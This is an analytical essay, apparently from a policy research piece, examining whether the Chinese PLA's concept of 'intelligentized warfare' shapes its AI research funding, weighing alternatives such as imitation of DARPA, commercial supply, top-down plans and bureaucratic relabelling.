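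Companies are offering more ambitious products. More than 500 private firms exhibited at a military technology fair in Beijing in May 2025. Their products included language models for military decisions and larger systems for command, training and simulated battles. Yuanting has combined DeepSeek's R1 model with a database of linked facts and also sells an assistant for military researchers. These products are evidence of what companies hope the PLA will buy, but 王 gives no sales figures.

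王 also cites the security company Recorded Future, which found that the PLA appeared to be trying to use generative AI for intelligence analysis and military planning. This is the reported use closest to the concept. A model that summarizes reports or drafts plans could give a commander more time to decide, or make an earlier decision possible.

One obstacle is that private companies cannot easily obtain military data, let alone clean and label it. 王 asks whether models trained on such a narrow range of data might be more likely to invent things, which would be a serious flaw in a system meant to speed up decisions.

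### Where the funding and the concept meet

The projects appear to fit the concept closely, but almost any military AI project probably would, because the concept covers any AI that processes information, supports decisions or runs autonomous weapons. Some of the contracts are for swarms and others are for decision support, while the soldier's helmet and the Northwestern project both link people with machines.

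The software that finds defective components and iFlytek Digital's speech translation system both fit the concept because they process information. PLA writers also include logistics, so a program that orders spare parts would count. Even the data-centre processor qualifies, because its entry requires features that help it run AI programs, though it could also run ordinary software such as payroll. Officials might have paid for all of these projects even if they had never heard of intelligentized warfare.

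A stricter test is to look for work that an informatized force would not need, because in such a force people still identify targets, choose weapons and direct each unit. The eye tracker fails because the soldier still makes the choice. The software that interprets a drone's video is borderline because it would have to decide which parts of the scene to report.

The underwater swarm fits the concept if its drones can take on new missions without an operator redirecting each one. The laboratory's robots that coordinate under jamming would also fit, but only if they had military funding. The Northwestern decision system probably fits too, though it is unclear from its title how much the machine would decide. The sums available for these clearer matches are small, at about $167,000 for the Northwestern system and no more than 200,000 yuan for the robots.

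Cognitive operations hardly appear in this evidence. None of the 66 pre-research entries or the laboratory's nine topics is about shaping what an opponent believes. Speech and translation software could help with such work, but the PLA also needs it for ordinary intelligence. The lack of dedicated projects is weak evidence that the PLA isn't interested, because a military would have good reason to keep them off an open list.

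## Does the concept decide the funding, or do other forces?

A project can fit the concept of intelligentized warfare without being funded because of it. An official might fund a drone swarm because PLA theorists expect swarms to win wars, because the United States has one, or because a good laboratory asked for the money. There is still a serious case that the concept shapes funding, because China has a planning system meant to turn ideas about future war into weapons.

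### From threat to weapon

Cheung's *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization* (2023), written testimony for a commission of the US Congress, describes this system as a "transmission belt". The leadership first forms a view of the threats China faces. The CMC turns that view into the military strategic guideline, which also sets broad priorities for building the force. A five-year plan for the whole PLA then breaks those priorities down into tasks. The plan issued in 2016 covered twelve areas, from political work and logistics to weapons and defence innovation.

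Weapons have a further layer of planning. The Equipment Development Department writes a long-term equipment strategy, which one pair of Chinese writers describes as "subordinate to" the guideline, and more detailed plans set out what to develop and when. The department's predecessor used a twenty-year strategy, a ten-year outline and five-year plans. Research funders presumably draw on these documents when they write their topic guides. If the process works as Cheung describes, a new idea of war should eventually affect what laboratories research.

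Only some of the steps linking the concept to AI funding are visible, and the five-year plans are the best documented. The national plan for 2021 to 2025 called for faster integration of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, and listed AI among seven fields for joint military and civilian development. The next plan makes the move to intelligentized warfare a priority.

The evidence for the steps on either side is weaker. As far as outsiders can tell, the PLA's guideline is still to prepare for informatized war. The equipment strategy and its plans are secret, so outsiders can't check whether they translate "intelligentization" into specific technologies such as drone swarms or decision software. At the last step, public guides and contracts do include AI projects, but those projects could have been included for reasons other than the concept.

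The Chinese government does not publish what it spends on defence research, which makes it hard to fill this gap by tracing the funding. Cheung roughly estimates from 2011 figures that this spending equals around 15% of the official defence budget, but gives no breakdown by technology.

The guideline also gives funders a reason, unrelated to theories of intelligentized war, to support military AI. By Cheung's account, the guideline has focused mainly on Taiwan since the early 1990s. Anyone planning for a war over Taiwan would want better software for finding ships, whatever they thought about the long-term future of warfare.

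### What Liu Guozhi said, and when

The best evidence that the concept decides the funding comes from Liu Guozhi, the Commission's former director. In October 2017, a CCTV News headline quoted him calling military intelligentization a strategic opportunity for the PLA to overtake its rivals. According to the Government of Canada's *Chinese military innovation in emerging technologies*, Liu expected AI to bring about a "profound military revolution" by changing how units fight, what equipment they use and how they generate combat power. He also warned that anyone who did not disrupt would be disrupted by others.

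Liu ran the Commission that oversees the Special Zone, and the Zone's 2020 call for ideas used similar language, accepting projects that could bring revolutionary change in the forms of combat. By January 2020, according to NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, the Commission oversaw groups of top scientists working on priorities that included "human-machine fusion intelligence". It had also started a fund for cutting-edge technologies.

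But biotechnology was another of those priorities, and Liu's warning about disruption applies equally to lasers and quantum sensors. Liu also headed a research agency, and people in that position have a strong incentive to argue that research will decide the next war.

Clay's article in The Diplomat describes the Zone as active since 2018, so neither the 2019 white paper, which refers to intelligent warfare on the horizon, nor the five-year plan that began in 2021 can have created it.

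The idea is older than both documents. According to the Government of Canada paper, the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described the "first signs" of unmanned and silent warfare and a trend toward intelligentization. In August 2014 the Political Bureau held a study session on a new military revolution caused partly by AI, and Xi called for vigorous military innovation. Kania's February 2017 testimony, *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, already had "intelligentized" warfare in its subtitle. The officials who designed the Zone could therefore have known the concept well, and Liu clearly did.

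Other policy goals are enough to explain why the Zone exists. The PLA's 2016 plan included defence technological innovation and military-civil fusion among its twelve areas, and a programme that pays civilian researchers for new military ideas serves both. The concept of intelligentized warfare is more likely to have influenced which projects the Zone chose once it was running. Comparing its first projects with those it funded after 2019 could test this, if the Zone ever published them.

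### Learning from DARPA

If the PLA were mainly imitating the United States, Chinese research topics should follow American ones after a delay. According to the Government of Canada paper, PLA strategists did follow the American Third Offset closely and tended to see it as directed against China. The Third Offset was an effort in the mid-2010s to keep a military lead through new technology. Xiao Tianliang, then vice-commandant of the PLA's National Defense University, thought that whoever first made a breakthrough in disruptive technology would seize the decisive opportunity.

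Civilian scholars have made a similar argument more recently. 刘 and 李 (2024), of Shanghai International Studies University, expect the American military's adoption of AI to push other states to make corresponding changes. They advise China to watch closely and prepare.

Commission money supported some of this monitoring, including Liu, Qin and colleagues' *Analysis of Layout of U.S. Defense Preresearch in Field of Data Intelligence* (2020), the study of ten DARPA projects. The team selected the projects from DARPA's budget documents by funding, key technologies and duration. One project was meant to produce software that can explain its conclusions to military users, and another to produce software that offers several competing explanations of events when reports are contradictory or deceptive.

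DARPA's budget for AI projects was set to rise from $352 million in fiscal year 2019 to a requested $459 million in 2021. Within that budget, funding for applications that combine people and machines would nearly double, from $105 million to $193 million.

Liu and colleagues' recommendations went beyond copying the list. They complained that Chinese military AI had weak core code and frequent algorithm flaws. They wanted work on AI chips and on algorithms to control autonomous platforms, and proposed combining unmanned equipment with the PLA's information network.

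The study also supports the case for the concept, because it interprets American projects through a changing theory of war. One DARPA project aimed to help AI cope with unfamiliar situations, and another dealt with chips for real-time machine learning. The study says the two would let machines complete the military's entire decision loop by themselves. That claim seems too broad for a chip project, and the study appears to fit American research into a Chinese theory of war.

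The Commission paid people to learn from DARPA, which is good evidence that American ideas reached it, but the study does not connect any American project to a later Chinese grant. Imitation is also hard to separate from the influence of the concept. PLA writers built much of their thinking about kill chains from American ideas, so a project that follows their theory will often resemble an American one.

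The advice about chips suggests a different motive, fear of being cut off from foreign technology. Liu and colleagues wanted China to develop its own high-end neural-network chips to escape American and European constraints. Cheung points out that Chinese defence researchers have worked under Western sanctions and export controls since the end of the 1980s. Most of the money in the 2022 pre-research list was for chips, components and test equipment, which this fear explains better than DARPA's example or intelligentized warfare does. The list has no known connection to the Zone.

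### What companies can sell

The PLA may also buy AI because so many Chinese companies make it. By July 2025, 360 of them had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large AI models, according to a Chinese research institute that 王 cites. If supply drove the spending, the PLA would buy most where the civilian market is strong, and its interests would shift after commercial breakthroughs. It would spend little on problems without civilian customers.

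The first two predictions hold up fairly well. iFlytek Digital, the most successful private supplier in the contract study, has ties to a commercial speech recognition company. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and according to 王, PLA hospitals had adopted the company's models by the end of that year.

The evidence fits the third prediction less well. The PLA hired a university to work on a swarm of underwater drones that can reorganize its own mission, which few civilian customers need. State-owned companies also earned far more from the PLA's AI contracts than private ones did. Supply seems to explain purchases of adaptable commercial software better than it explains specialized research.

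The Zone is a special case because it exists to find civilian ideas. Its projects would probably lean toward whatever civilian laboratories do well, even if its reviewers had no theory of future war. The boom in large language models came too late to explain why the Zone was founded, but it could have changed the proposals that arrived later.

### Orders from the top

The concept and the funding could also share a cause. In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan mostly concerns the civilian economy, but its goals also include using AI to support military command, war-gaming and defence equipment. If this plan and Xi's directives drove both the concept and the funding, civilian and military funders would choose similar subjects and expand them at about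 the same time, whatever PLA theorists wrote.

The subjects do overlap. The science ministry's 2020 guide to the civilian research programme that carries out the plan (科技部, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*) lists five directions, and a PLA theorist's list could look much the same. They include collective intelligence (群体智能), which can involve groups of people as well as machines; hybrid intelligence, which combines human and machine abilities; and autonomous systems.

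The guide offered about 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks, well above the combined ceiling of the 2022 military list. For many of the tasks, applicants had to find at least twice the grant amount from other sources. A university group that studies teams of robots could therefore develop its methods with civilian money and later offer the results to the military.

Top-level instructions still tend to treat the economy and defence together. Jiang (2026), in *Military official emphasizes innovation, self-reliance*, reported that a senior military official called for developing frontier fields, including AI, quantum information, aerospace and deep-sea exploration, to strengthen both. Cheung (2025) describes China's innovation model as authoritarian and "mobilizational". In such a system, one signal from the top can move both ministries and the military, so their agreement on AI is weak evidence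 that the PLA's own theory persuaded anyone.

Both the concept and the research predate the 2017 plan, however. The 2013 textbook already described a trend toward intelligentization. In June 2017, a month before the plan came out, CETC flew 119 fixed-wing drones in a swarm test, beating its earlier record of 67, according to the Government of Canada paper. The plan better explains the growth of military AI after 2017 than its beginnings.

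### The right words

Five-year plans secure money for years at a time, and Cheung thinks there is "almost certainly intensive bureaucratic rivalry" over whose priorities get funded. Researchers know what their funders want to read, so a laboratory that has worked on radar for twenty years has an obvious reason to call its next radar intelligent. If such relabeling were common, the official vocabulary would spread faster than AI itself, and projects with little AI would be listed under intelligent-sounding headings.

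The airless tyre on the swarm laboratory's list looks like an example, although the PLA may not be paying for it. The DARPA study may contain another, since researchers who depend on the Commission's money might well mention the changing theory of war in their abstract whether or not it guided their research.

A policy can also continue after the official term for it disappears. The 2021 five-year plan dropped the term "military-civil fusion", but Cheung lists a series of measures in the plan to bring the civilian and defence economies together. Counting official terms is therefore a poor way to measure what China funds.

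Relabelling is harder when the funder sets measurable requirements. A team cannot pass off an ordinary headset as the eye tracker from the 2022 list, because the guide specifies how fast and how accurate the device must be. Applicants to the Zone's open call could describe the "disruptive potential" of their work in their own words, so the Zone may be more exposed to relabelling than funders that publish detailed specifications.

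### Choosing among other people's ideas

All of these forces can affect a single project. An engineer might read about an American drone swarm, build a version with software developed under a civilian grant, describe it as intelligentized and submit it to the Commission. A reviewer who shares Liu Guozhi's view of AI might then choose it over a proposal for a better battery. The concept would have determined which project got funded, even though none of the technical ideas came from it.

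The concept most plausibly acts as a filter, because that role fits both the open calls and the evidence that topics come from many places. The Commission's open house day in September 2020 worked a little like this, although AI was only one of the fields it favoured, so a good deal of other work also got through. For topic guides, the concept could matter earlier, when officials decide which suggestions to turn into numbered entries.

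If the concept works as a filter, reviewers should reject proposals without AI more often than equally good proposals with it. Testing this would require data on both rejected and successful applications.
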